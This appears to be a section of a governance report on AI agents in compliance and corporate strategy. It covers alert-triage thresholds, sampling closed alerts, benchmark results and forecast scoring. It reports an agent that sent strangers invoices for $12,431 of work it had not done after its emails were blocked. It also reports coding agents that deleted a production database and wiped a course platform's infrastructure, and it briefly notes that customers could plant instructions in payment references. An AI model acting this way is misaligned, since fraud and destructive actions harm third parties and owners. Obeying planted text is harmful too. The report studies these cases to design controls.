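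When someone asks for the data a firm holds about them, the agent first checks their identity. It then searches the firm's systems for records about that person, removes other people's data and anything the law exempts, and puts the rest in a file. A named person should approve the file before it is sent. Sending it to an impostor is a data breach, which the firm may have to report to the data protection authority within 72 hours.

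US law prohibits a bank from disclosing a suspicious activity report or anything that would reveal one. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), the agencies restated in September that banks may still share the underlying facts and transactions. The bank could therefore give the café owner a list of deposits but not the investigator's note that mentions a report. An agent that treats every document naming the owner as the owner's data would send the note too.

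A firm can test how an agent handles customers' requests for their data by planting records of fictitious customers in several systems, along with records of another customer with the same name and an email that discusses somebody else. It should count missing records and wrongly included ones separately, and report the share of files that contain any of the second kind. If one record in 1,000 belongs to the wrong person and a typical file has 200 records, 18% of files will contain at least one wrong record. The test should also include requests from impostors who know the customer's address and date of birth.

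### Replying to a regulator

In July 2026 the Swedish bank Swedbank and its New York branch agreed to pay $50 million to New York's financial regulator. Morrison Foerster point out that the penalty was for lack of candour with the regulator, not for the bank's money-laundering controls. The regulator found that the bank had failed to produce information it had demanded in several special report requests, according to Orrick's *NYDFS fines foreign bank $50M for allegedly withholding information from investigators* (2026).

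The requests followed the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak from the law firm Mossack Fonseca. According to *Swedbank fined $50 million by New York authorities over Panama Papers revelations*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), Swedbank failed to report relationships connected with the firm, did not acknowledge that European regulators were making inquiries, and withheld information about its subsidiaries in Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia.

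An agent could leave the same gaps without intending to hide anything. If it can search only the New York branch's files, it will find nothing about a Latvian subsidiary and may write that the bank has no such relationships. The agent should first split the request into separate questions and list the companies, dates and systems that each one covers. For each answer, it should then record what it searched and which document supports each statement. A person can check an answer such as "We searched these four systems and found no records", and the regulator can tell from it where the bank did not look.

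Disclosing too much can also harm the firm, which may hand over its lawyers' confidential advice or admit to a breach that the agent inferred from an incomplete file. A lawyer should check for both, and the officer who signs should see the list of searches as well as the finished letter before signing. If the work will not be ready in time, that officer can ask for an extension before the deadline, which is safer than sending a partial answer that looks complete.

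A rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would require US banks' anti-money-laundering compliance officers to be in the United States and accessible to regulators, according to McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*.

### Separate thresholds for closing and escalating

The agent needs one threshold for closing an alert alone and another for sending it straight to an investigator, with an analyst taking the alerts in between. Let *p* be the probability that an alert concerns real laundering. Suppose an analyst's quick review costs $35 and catches 70% of suspicious alerts, a full investigation costs $300 and catches all of them, and a missed case does $20,000 of harm. If the analyst never escalates an innocent customer, the expected costs are:

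- Close without review: 20,000*p*
- Quick review first: 35 + *p*(0.7 × 300 + 0.3 × 20,000) = 35 + 6,210*p*
- Investigate at once: 300

Closing is cheapest when *p* is below about 0.25%, and immediate investigation is cheapest when it is above about 4.3%. Both thresholds are far below 50%, so an agent that investigates only when the café owner is probably laundering money will close almost every alert. If investigations cost twice as much, the upper threshold rises to 8.8% and the lower one hardly changes.

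The $20,000 cost of a miss is the least reliable number in the calculation. Victims of the crime bear most of the harm from a miss, and the bank may never pay anything for it. FinCEN's April proposal (FinCEN, 2026) would focus enforcement on significant or systemic failures of a bank's programme, so a bank that estimated the cost of a miss from its own fines would put it close to zero. But the fines could be larger than the bank expects, because an agent that repeats one mistake in hundreds of alerts may cause a systemic failure.

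Accuracy is a poor measure of an agent that reviews alerts. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025) reports that false alarms often make up more than 95% of the alerts from rule-based monitoring. At that rate, an agent that closed every alert would be right more than 95% of the time.

Ordinary feedback makes the agent look even better, because investigators report needless escalations but hardly anyone reports wrong closures. If a manager adjusts the agent to reduce its recorded errors, it will escalate less and miss more cases, even as its record improves.

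### Sampling the closed alerts

A bank can find these misses only by reopening alerts that the agent has closed. Suppose the agent closes 10,000 alerts a month, 50 of them (0.5%) wrongly, and an expert reviews a random sample of 200. The chance that the sample contains no misses is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so in more than one month in three the expert would find no errors even though the agent had missed 50 suspicious cases.

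An agent with a much higher miss rate could also produce a sample of 200 with no misses. By the 3/*n* bound from the section on thresholds, the true rate could be 1.5%, or 150 misses a month.

| Closed alerts reviewed | Expected misses found | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 1 | 37% |
| 600 at random | 3 | 5% |
| 1,000 at random | 5 | 0.7% |
| 200 weighted towards risk | 3 | 5% |

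Even the sample of 1,000 gives only a rough estimate. If the expert finds five misses, the 95% range for the true rate is about 0.2% to 1.2%, or 16 to 116 misses a month. A bank that can review only 200 alerts a month can pool five months of reviews, as long as the agent and the mix of alerts don't change much over that period.

Weighting the sample makes 200 reviews more likely to find a miss. Suppose 2,000 of the closed alerts involve new customers, cash businesses or transfers abroad, and these contain 40 of the 50 misses. The expert reviews 150 of them and 50 of the other 8,000. The chance of finding no misses falls to about 5%, the same as with 600 random reviews.

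To estimate the total number of misses, the bank has to weight each review by the number of alerts it represents, which is about 13 in the risky group and 160 in the ordinary group. Three misses in the risky group therefore imply about 40 altogether, whereas applying the overall rate of three in 200 to all the alerts would give 150. A single miss in the ordinary group would add 160 to the estimate, which suggests that 50 reviews are too few to measure that group well.

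Weighting can also make misses harder to find. If all 50 misses were among the ordinary alerts, the weighted sample would have a 73% chance of including none of them. The bank should therefore keep part of the sample random. It should also define risk by facts about the customer and the transaction rather than by the agent's own risk score, since the agent closed these alerts because it had classified them as safe.

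If the expert recognises only 70% of misses, the chance that 200 random reviews turn up nothing rises from 37% to 50%.

At the costs used for the thresholds, the agent in this example should not close these alerts alone. Quick reviews of all 10,000 would cost $350,000 and catch 35 of the 50 misses, preventing $700,000 of harm. To show that the miss rate is below the 0.25% threshold, the bank would need to review about 1,200 closures and find no misses, or more if its reviewers make mistakes.

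A bank can supplement the sample by running the agent on old alerts that led to a suspicious activity report and counting how many it would have closed. This test measures missed cases directly and needs fewer reviews, but it covers only the kinds of laundering that the bank's staff noticed at the time.

### What three evaluations measured

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) is the closest public test to an alert queue. Its system gathers evidence about an alert from policy documents, the customer profile, transactions and similar past cases, and gives every item an identifier. A language model recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating, and must cite an identifier for each factual claim. A program then rejects any invented citation and any figure that disagrees with the evidence. The system also makes small changes to the case and checks whether the recommendation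 and its reasons change as they should.

For every 100 suspicious alerts, the system escalated 75 and left the other 25 to be dismissed or only monitored. It also escalated about 67 innocent alerts, a precision of 53%. Simple rules caught 78 suspicious alerts but escalated about 355 innocent ones. The system therefore avoided roughly 290 needless investigations but missed three more suspicious alerts than the rules did. At $300 an investigation, that saves about $87,000, so the system is the better choice if a miss costs less than about $29,000. A language model without the retrieved evidence did worse than the full system on both counts, catching 60 suspicious alerts and escalating about 134 innocent ones.

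The evidence requirement also made the explanations easier to check. In the full system, 98% of the model's citations pointed to evidence that existed, compared with 62% without retrieval. An explanation can cite real documents and still misrepresent why the model decided as it did, so Torres and colleagues removed a key piece of evidence and ran the case again. The system scored 76% on this test, which required it to stop citing the missing item and to adjust its reasoning or decision. If the agent cites matching card sales as its reason for closing the café's alert, but recommends closure just as firmly without them, an auditor should not rely on that reason.

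The alerts were synthetic. Most came from a dataset of 20,000 modelled on the confidential records of one bank, Spar Nord, and others from a simulator that plants known laundering patterns. The researchers themselves mapped the datasets' labels onto the three recommendations, and no investigators judged the explanations. A bank's live alerts involve missing data, local rules and criminals who adapt, so both error rates could be quite different in practice.

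Adverse media screening is a smaller task that often feeds into triage. It involves searching the news for signs that a customer is involved in crime. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an agent that reads the top ten web results for a name and gives the person a risk score from 0 to 1. The researchers tested it with three models on four groups of people.

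| Group | Mean score across the three models |
|---|---|
| Prolific computer scientists | 0.015 to 0.029 |
| People in prominent public office | 0.063 to 0.087 |
| People on regulators' watchlists | 0.167 to 0.179 |
| People under US sanctions | 0.730 to 0.863 |

The groups' mean scores are in the right order, but they don't show the error rate. A mean of 0.17 for the watchlist group could come from everyone scoring about 0.17, or from one person in six scoring 1 and the rest scoring 0. In the second case, a bank that relied on the score would miss most of the people whom regulators had warned about or penalised.

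The two groups at the extremes are also easier to assess than real customers, because sanctions get news coverage and well-published scientists' papers fill the first page of search results. A bank's typical customer has a common name and little press coverage. The system checks the model's confidence that a document describes "a person named" the customer, so an article about a namesake would also qualify. It uses only English-language sources, so it could easily miss a fraud conviction reported only in a Polish newspaper.

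The third evaluation begins after triage, with a known crime. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) has 24 tasks built from real cryptocurrency incidents between 2018 and 2025, with 5.05 million transfers on Ethereum. The agent receives a few transfers linked to the incident, 14 on average, and has up to 50 rounds of queries to find the other transfers involved in the laundering. GPT-6 Astra attempted each task once. On average, 81% of the transfers it submitted were correct, and it found 60% of those it should have found.

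The average gives equal weight to an incident with 20 laundering transfers and one with 431,719. In the three largest cases, the agent found fewer than 2% of the relevant transfers, although more than 85% of what it submitted was correct. Across all 24 cases combined, it found about 1.7%. An investigator who saw only the submitted list would have had little reason to suspect that nearly all the relevant transfers were missing.

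According to the logs, the agent missed records in the largest cases because it stopped before retrieving most of the relevant ones. In the BadgerDAO case, it retrieved all 189 relevant transfers but submitted only six transfers, one of which was correct. More searching would help with the first problem but not the second, so a bank should record both what its agent retrieves and what it uses. Some omissions were reasonable. In one case, 192 of the 193 relevant transfers that the agent retrieved but left out had a value of zero.

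A bank's caseload differs from AMLBench in two ways. Every case in the benchmark involves a real incident, so the results don't measure how often an agent would accuse an innocent customer. And a public blockchain shows each transfer from one account to the next, whereas a bank usually loses sight of money once it reaches another bank.

### Whether agents should close low-risk alerts

The argument for letting agents close alerts starts with the number of false alarms. If a bank receives 10,000 alerts a month, 95% of them are false alarms and each takes half an hour, analysts spend 4,750 hours a month on innocent customers and have less time for the rest. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says that agents halve the time its staff need to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). Faster research is useful, but it doesn't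 show how many of the resulting decisions are right.

Better monitoring software could also reduce the volume of alerts, but banks should read the claims for it carefully. Nie and colleagues compare a machine-learning system, whose false positives were below 3%, with rule-based systems, where they were above 95%. The first figure may be a share of innocent transactions and the second a share of alerts. If one transaction in 1,000 is suspicious and a system wrongly flags 3% of the innocent ones, about 97% of its alerts are still false.

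Analysts also make mistakes, and two of them may treat the same alert differently. An agent's miss rate of 0.5% therefore means little until the bank knows its analysts' miss rate on similar alerts. The bank can measure this by having experts review a mix of alerts closed by the agent and by analysts, without telling the experts which are which.

US policy is becoming somewhat more favourable to the use of agents. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* notes that FinCEN's proposal acknowledges that no institution can detect every illicit transaction. The proposed rule would also give banks credit for using AI if they can demonstrate results, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*. The rule was still a proposal in October 2026 and would take effect a year after FinCEN issues the final version.

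The main argument against letting an agent close alerts is that its misses are numerous and hidden. Chartis Research's *The third era of alert adjudication* points out that a system that scores an alert nine out of ten as a false alarm may be wrong one time in ten, which at high volume means many suppressed cases. The agent's consistency can make this worse, because a launderer who finds a payment pattern whose alerts it closes can repeat that pattern until somebody changes the agent. A launderer who gets one payment past an overworked analyst can't count on the next analyst to miss it too. Customers could also plant instructions for the agent in payment references and other text they write.

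The other objection is about responsibility. The NewsLink Group (2025) argues in a trade magazine for community banks that software may group alerts or label them as probably benign, but that a person must make the final decision on each one. It adds that an examiner will not accept "the algorithm did it" as an explanation.

A bank remains responsible for the alerts its agent closes, but this doesn't determine how closely a person must review each one. Banks already let monitoring software decide which transactions raise an alert, and an officer is accountable for the settings. An officer could be accountable for a rule for closing alerts in the same way. However, anyone can read a setting such as "cash above $10,000" and predict what it will do, but they can't predict in this way whether a language model will judge a café's transactions suspicious.

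That difference suggests starting with closures that ordinary software can confirm, such as closing a second alert about a transaction an analyst is already investigating. This is easy to reverse and hides nothing, because the first alert stays open. It therefore belongs in tier 1 of the scheme for sorting actions, even though closing alerts in general belongs in tier 2. For the café, the agent can assemble the file and recommend a decision, but an analyst should approve it until the bank has reviewed enough closures of that type to know the miss rate.

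## Long-horizon strategic support: forecasts, scenarios and recommendations

A firm seldom learns whether an agent's strategic advice was right. It can still score the forecasts behind the advice, test whether a recommendation stays the same when the question changes slightly, and limit how much executives rely on the rest of the advice. Suppose a manufacturer asks an agent which of its two plants to close, and whether to spend the savings on entering a neighbouring country's market. The agent reads cost reports and market studies, works through scenarios and writes a paper, and the board decides.

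### Why success rates say little

The bound from the section on thresholds allows for an error rate of 26% even after ten good decisions in a row. By the time a board has made ten decisions, the firm will have replaced the model several times, so the record would describe an agent the firm no longer uses.

It is also unclear what counts as an error, because a good decision can turn out badly. If entering the new country has a 70% chance of earning $10 million and a 30% chance of losing $8 million, the expected gain is $4.6 million. A firm that can absorb the loss should enter, and a loss would not show that the decision was wrong. Even over ten decisions each, an adviser whose recommendations work out 50% of the time has a 24% chance of matching or beating one whose recommendations work out 70% of the time.

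The firm also never sees how the alternative would have turned out. If it closes the northern plant and profits rise, closing the southern one might have raised them more, or demand might have recovered anyway. Advice that the board rejects often leaves no result to evaluate, so the agent's record mostly covers advice the board agreed with.

### Running a company in a simulator

A simulator avoids some of these problems. Researchers can simulate years in hours and rerun the same market with a different decision-maker.

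In June 2026, Princeton University researchers released CEO-Bench, in which an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes the set-up. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. The agent sets prices, advertising, research spending and server capacity, and negotiates with business customers. It cannot see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it has to infer both from cancellations, support tickets and complaints. Costs are immediate, while revenue and damage to the company's reputation can take weeks to appear.

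Whether the best agents beat simple rules depended on the version of the benchmark. In the first results, three of 14 models ended their best run with more than $1 million: Claude Fable 5 with $47.15 million, Claude Opus 4.8 with $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 with $21.3 million. A fixed set of rules that never called a language model reached $15.76 million, less than these three but more than the other 11. In a revised version, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 were the only models to finish above $1 million, and all three finished below the rule-based baseline.

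Judging an unreliable agent by its best run also overstates how well it would do for a real company, which gets only one run. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its three runs. With those counted as zero, it averaged about $7.1 million, less than half of what the rule-based baseline earned. However, the baseline had an advantage because the researchers chose its settings by trying many combinations in the same simulator.

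The score counts only cash, so it can miss things a board would want to know. In its best run, Opus 4.8 had no customers left by the middle of the simulation and still finished with the second-highest total. The Decoder also reports that two models acted less often and did worse inside the coding tools Claude Code and Codex than in the researchers' own software. A firm that buys a strategy product should test the whole product, since a good result for the underlying model may not carry over.

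In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) put eight firms in one market, so each firm's result also depends on its rivals. Every firm starts with $500,000 in cash and the same inventory. Each week its agent can change prices, purchasing, advertising and development spending, and bid for large orders. The nine decision-makers were eight agents built on different models and a fixed policy called Rule CEO. The researchers ran all nine possible line-ups of eight under three sets of random events, for a total of 27 main runs and 24 results for each decision-maker. A firm's result is its final cash plus the resale value of its inventory, minus what it started with.

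| Decision-maker | Mean result | Bankruptcies in 24 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$117,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,000 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,000 | 0 |
| Rule CEO | −$47,000 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$115,000 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$120,000 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,000 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,000 | 3 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$435,000 | 9 |

Only 16 of the 216 firms went bankrupt, but 145 ended with a loss. When the researchers repeated one set of random events, the ranking held on average and the top two stayed profitable. Qwen's average switched between profit and loss, so its small gain is probably not meaningful.

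Yan and colleagues also reran the market with Rule CEO in an agent's place and the same seven rivals and random events, a comparison no real board can make. GPT-5.6 Sol earned $132,000 more than Rule CEO did in its place, but its rivals together did $221,000 worse than they did against Rule CEO. GPT-6 Astra earned $116,000 more than Rule CEO, and its rivals did $350,000 better. The researchers tentatively suggest that Sol took more customers from its rivals, while Astra's rivals cut their spending by more than they lost in revenue.

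These effects on particular rivals were fairly consistent over five comparisons in only four of the 56 pairings of an agent with a rival. A real firm doesn't choose its competitors, so advice that works against one set of competitors may fail against the ones it faces.

### Moving money between business units

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a narrower decision: how much capital a company should move between its business units. The benchmark is also called CEO-Bench but is unrelated to the Princeton one. The model receives the company's finances, its past allocations, limits on what it may move, and conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing. A program then scores the model's plan against several acceptable strategies for that scenario.

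Five models each attempted 13 scenarios. Of the 65 plans, 60 obeyed the limits, but 21 moved too little money by the test's standard. The models were much more reliable at staying within the limits than at judging how much money to move.

In one scenario, a company had 8.2 months of cash left and heavy debt, and one of its units was in a fast-growing market. The marketing head wanted to shift 20% to 25% of capital to that unit, while the technology head warned that it could absorb only six percentage points. Claude 3.5 Haiku shifted 21%, in effect following one adviser and ignoring the others. In another scenario, a shock cut a favoured unit's market by 35%, and the same model moved only 3% of capital away from the unit. Because the first shift was too large and the second too small, a firm could not correct the model by always asking for a bigger or smaller change.

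The standard for "too little" is disputable. It draws on research by the consultancy McKinsey, which found that companies that moved more of their capital over a decade created more value, but this may be because healthy companies have more money to move. The models were also small or old, each ran once per scenario, and no human executives took the test, so the ranking of models means little. The kinds of failure are more useful, because a firm can check its own agent for them.

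### What a simulated market shows about a real firm

*Business Arena* (2026), which describes another simulated marketplace, argues that real markets have hidden conditions, connected decisions and no single correct path, and that a simulator without these features is easier to score but leaves out much of what makes business hard. CEO Arena has no financing, labour market or regulation. The Princeton test reduces the product to a quality score and leaves out compliance and fundraising.

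CEO Arena also stops scoring on day 500. Extra capacity, know-how, goodwill and unfinished projects have no value of their own on that day, so an agent that invests for the following year scores worse than one that stops investing. A board considering expansion into a new country would usually prefer the agent that keeps investing.

Simulators can still show how much an agent's results vary between runs, how it reacts to a shock and whether it beats simple rules. If an agent repeatedly goes bankrupt in a simplified market, and the software around it isn't to blame, that is a good reason not to give it control of a budget. A profit is weaker evidence, because the agent may have discovered the programmed rules that simulated customers follow, and real customers may not follow them. Neither result predicts what the agent would earn for a particular firm. Yan and colleagues say that nobody has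 tested whether their findings transfer to real companies.

Skill at one kind of strategic task may not carry over to another either. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agent designs with four models on tasks ranging from answering set questions to making a series of decisions, and found none that was reliable across these tasks.

Experiments with real money have their own problems. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 small online businesses, five for each of three models, and all of them lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business started on 30 November with $1,000 and that people were not allowed to help. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, although it made no sales and an agent that spent nothing would have done better. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an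 average of $203.

By contrast, in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra ended a simulated year of running a vending machine with about $15,500 on average. The gap between the two results doesn't show how much the simulator overstates the agent's ability, because the tests used different model versions and businesses and ran for very different lengths of time. Few people could make a new business profitable in 77 hours either.

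### How advice changes people's judgement

How an agent's paper changes a board's decision matters more than the paper's quality. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked more than 300 managers and executives to look at the recent share price of the chipmaker Nvidia and forecast the price a month later. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues while others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could revise. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than those of the people who had talked to colleagues.

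All these forecasts were about one company's shares. If the price had jumped, the optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate. The accuracy result is therefore weaker evidence than the rise in confidence, which didn't depend on how the price later moved.

Other experiments are more favourable. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people forecasting questions and a language model to consult. People with a strong model that offered forecasts were 24% to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker model that offered none. The gain was similar when the researchers told the strong model to give poor forecasting advice, so something other than good advice may explain part of it. For example, people may think harder about a question when they have to discuss it.

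*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2024) measured business results for 640 small-business owners in Kenya, who had either an AI mentor on WhatsApp or a standard business guide for five months. On average, the mentor made no difference. Owners who were already doing well did more than 15% better with it, while those who were struggling did about 10% worse, possibly because they asked about harder problems. These owners acted alone, whereas board members have colleagues who can object. Even so, the result shows why an adviser should not be judged by its average effect alone, since the firms in trouble may be the ones that ask for the riskiest advice.

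BCG argues that its decision agents limit bias because leaders start from the same data and can test assumptions during the meeting, though it gives no measurements of this. A shared briefing paper can stop departments from arguing over whose figures are right, but if the paper is wrong, it may mislead everyone in the same direction. BCG describes an agent that provides a preliminary assessment at the meeting, and it tells leaders to be ready to challenge the agent's output. They will find that easier if they have already written down their own views.

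Each executive can record a preferred option and a few probabilities before opening the agent's paper, and revise them afterwards. This lets the firm measure how much executives rely on the agent. If an executive gives a licence application a 40% chance of approval, the agent says 80% and the executive moves to 70%, they have moved 30 of the 40 points, or 75% of the way. If the regulator then refuses the licence, the agent made the executive's forecast less accurate.

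With enough questions, the firm can run its own small experiment. For each question, it randomly picks half of the executives to see the agent's estimate after they have written theirs. If those who see it don't end up more accurate, the firm has little reason to let the estimates influence its decisions.

### Scoring dated forecasts

Strategic advice depends on many smaller predictions, and a firm can check some of them within months. Each needs a probability, a date and wording that makes clear whether it came true. For example, "there is a 20% chance that the largest competitor cuts its list price by 31 March" can be scored after that date, whereas "competition may intensify" is too vague to be proved wrong.

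The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

In this invented example, the baseline is how often similar events happened in the past.

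| Forecast for 2027 | Agent | Baseline | Happened? | Agent's penalty | Baseline's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest competitor cuts its list price by 31 March | 20% | 30% | No | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Regulator grants the import licence by 30 June | 90% | 80% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Freight costs rise by over 10% by 30 June | 70% | 30% | No | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| A local distributor signs by 30 September | 80% | 60% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.16 |
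| Average | | | | 0.145 | 0.095 |

The agent was closer on three of the four questions but scored worse overall because it was confidently wrong about freight. A count of correct forecasts would not have shown this, and confident mistakes are the most likely to lead a board into a bad commitment.

The score rewards honest probabilities. If an event's true probability is *p* and the agent states *f*, the expected penalty is

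*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The agent can reduce (*f* − *p*)² to zero by stating the true probability, so exaggerating in either direction makes its expected score worse. The other term, *p*(1 − *p*), comes from chance, so even a perfect forecaster expects a penalty of 0.21 on an event with a true probability of 70%. Scores are comparable only on the same questions, because a forecaster who gets easy ones will look better.

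Four forecasts are very little evidence of whether the agent forecasts better than the baseline. If the agent's penalty is on average 0.05 lower than the baseline's, and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, the average gap reaches twice its standard error after about 64 questions, because 0.2/√64 = 0.025. At 20 questions a quarter, that takes less than a year. The same number of board decisions would take decades. This calculation assumes that the questions are reasonably independent, but forecasts of freight rates, fuel prices and shipping delays may all fail for the same reason.

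Most of the forecasts should cover outcomes that the firm can check whatever the board decides. If the firm stays out of the new country, it can't score a forecast of its sales there, but it can still score forecasts of local wages, competitors' prices and import rules. The forecasts should also be compared with a baseline that isn't too easy to beat, such as last year's figure, the average of similar past cases or the executives' own forecasts.

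An agent's good record on three-month forecasts is weak evidence that its five-year forecasts will be accurate. The firm can get some earlier evidence by asking what should be visible in six months if the five-year forecast is right, such as a signed distributor or a certain number of trial customers. Even accurate forecasts don't guarantee a good recommendation. The agent may predict both plants' costs perfectly but never consider selling one as a going concern, which is another reason for executives to list the options before reading its paper.

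### Rerunning and backtesting a recommendation

A recommendation that changes with the wording of the question is of little use. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions*, Doshi, Bell, Mirzayev and Vanneste (2025) asked several language models to evaluate business models, varying the prompts and assigned roles. Single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but the combined rankings tended to resemble those of human experts. Agreement with experts doesn't mean that the highly ranked businesses would succeed. Averaging many runs also reduces only random variation, not any bias the runs share.

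For the plant decision, a firm could run the agent 20 times with the northern plant listed first and 20 times with it listed second. If the agent recommends closing the northern plant in 18 of the first 20 runs but only 7 of the other 20, the order is strongly influencing the recommendation. The firm can also test other changes that should not affect the recommendation, such as paraphrasing the request or deleting a sentence that says which plant the chief executive would prefer to close.

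Other changes to the inputs should affect the recommendation. If the firm lowers demand for the northern plant's products by 30% in the inputs, the case for keeping the plant should weaken. The most useful result is often the point at which the recommendation flips. If theagent recommends closing the plant unless closure costs exceed $12 million, the board knows to investigate those costs next. The firm can also remove each department's submission in turn. If the recommendation changes only when the sales department's paper is removed, the agent may be following a single adviser, as Haiku did in the study by Dai and colleagues.

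Dai and colleagues also cite earlier research in which models wrote coherent strategies but had trouble responding to competitors, differentiating the company and avoiding conventional choices. An agent can give the same advice on every run and still recommend what every competitor's agent recommends. Reruns won't reveal this, so someone should ask what the firm would do differently from its rivals if it followed the advice.

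Backtesting, which means running the agent on past decisions, may be a quick way to get more cases, but it should use only events that happened after the model's training data ends. If a model is asked whether to expand a travel business in January 2020, and its training data covers the pandemic that followed, telling it to ignore that information is not a reliable fix. The agent's search tools must also return only documents from before the decision date, in the form they had then, since later updates to an old web page can reveal the result.

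Testing a model only on events after its training data ends leaves little to test on. If the data ends in June 2026, a firm testing the model in December has six months of events, and with a newer model it may have only weeks. A backtest can therefore check forecasts of freight prices a quarter ahead, but not forecasts for a five-year market entry, at least not with a model the firm would still want to use.

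Forecast scores, reruns, backtests and executives' written views each check a different part of the advice. Nobody has tested them together as a procedure for company boards, so a firm should expect to adjust the details.

### When the advice becomes an action

The agent is more than an adviser if the firm lets it carry out a plan that the board has approved. For example, a board might divide an advertising budget equally among four regions and let the agent move one percentage point a week towards the regions with the best results. Each move is small and easy to reverse. But if the agent takes a point from the same region every week, that region has no budget left after 25 weeks, and the firm has in effect withdrawn from it without anyone deciding to.

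The limit should apply to the total change since the board's last decision. If no region may fall more than five points below its approved share, the agent has to stop after five weeks and ask for permission to go further. Granting that permission is a strategic decision, even if the next move is worth only $2,000. Dai and colleagues also saw models repeatedly fund a unit in one round and cut its funding in the next. A minimum interval between reversals would prevent this.

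The results that guide such an agent can mislead it. A region with less advertising will probably sell less, which then looks like a reason to cut its advertising further. To check whether the region is really weak, the firm can keep advertising at the original level in a few randomly chosen districts and compare their sales with the rest.

An agent with a broad goal may also make strategic choices that its owner never considered. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven agents each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After email providers blocked one agent's messages, it began sending strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. The seven agents earned no revenue in 72 hours. A standing plan therefore has to list the permitted ways of reaching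 the goal, and the agent should have no tools for any others.

### How much control advice needs

The argument for lighter control is that advice does not commit the firm to act. The board can reject it, several people usually discuss it, and firms have long bought consultants' reports without formally testing their accuracy. Requiring approval for every search or spreadsheet an agent produces would cost a lot and prevent very little harm.

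The opposing argument is that software has no action to block when an agent only influences someone's thinking. A wrong order leaves a tool call and a copy with the supplier, but there may be no trace when an agent persuades a chief executive that the northern plant has no future. In BCG's 2026 survey, about 42% of chief executives said they personally use agents every week, so much of this influence may happen before anyone writes a board paper. The board may then mistake the agent's view for the chief executive's own and have no reason to question where it came from.

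A person's formal power to decide only partly shows who determined a decision. Baum and Laux's causal test is whether the decision would have been the same without the person, and it can be applied to the agent too. If all the directors preferred the southern plant before reading the agent's paper and the northern plant afterwards, the agent determined the result, even though the minutes record a vote.

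The evidence supports light control over what an agent may read and calculate, and stricter control over how executives use its conclusions. The experiments on advice have conflicting results, and none followed boards through large, irreversible decisions, so a firm can't assume either that its executives will correct the agent or that the agent will improve their judgement. The scheme for sorting actions already requires a named executive to write the plant recommendation. The agent can write one too, but its version should stay sealed until the executive has finished, so that the firm can compare the two.

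Anyone who brings a proposal to the board should say whether an agent helped to form it, and should be able to defend the main claims with evidence that does not depend on the agent's judgement. The agent's probabilities shouldn't settle a close decision until it has beaten a baseline on enough scored forecasts. If its paper leads the directors to reverse their written views on something the firm cannot undo, the board should postpone the vote and ask somebody who has not read the paper to assess the same question.

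## Records that let a decision be reconstructed

A decision record has to let someone who was not there work out what happened, what evidence the decision was based on, which policy and authority it was made under, and who could have stopped it. Most agent software already logs what the agent did, but those logs contain very little of the other information.

### What an execution log leaves out

An execution log lists each prompt, tool call and result, with the time. If an auditor asks about the $30,000 glove contract, the log shows that the agent called the sending tool at 10:42 and that the call succeeded. It doesn't show what the manager's signing limit was that day, which version of the spending rule was in force, or whether anyone had a chance to object before the agent sent the message.

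*Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) describes three incidents involving coding agents in which public accounts identify the agent and its action, but not the policy or permission settings that allowed it. In July 2025, an agent on the Replit platform deleted a production database. In August 2025, a user reported that an agent in the coding tool Cursor had run a destructive command. In February 2026, Claude Code wiped the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, a course platform, including two and a half years of student submissions, which the operator restored from backups. The companies' own files may contain more than the public accounts.

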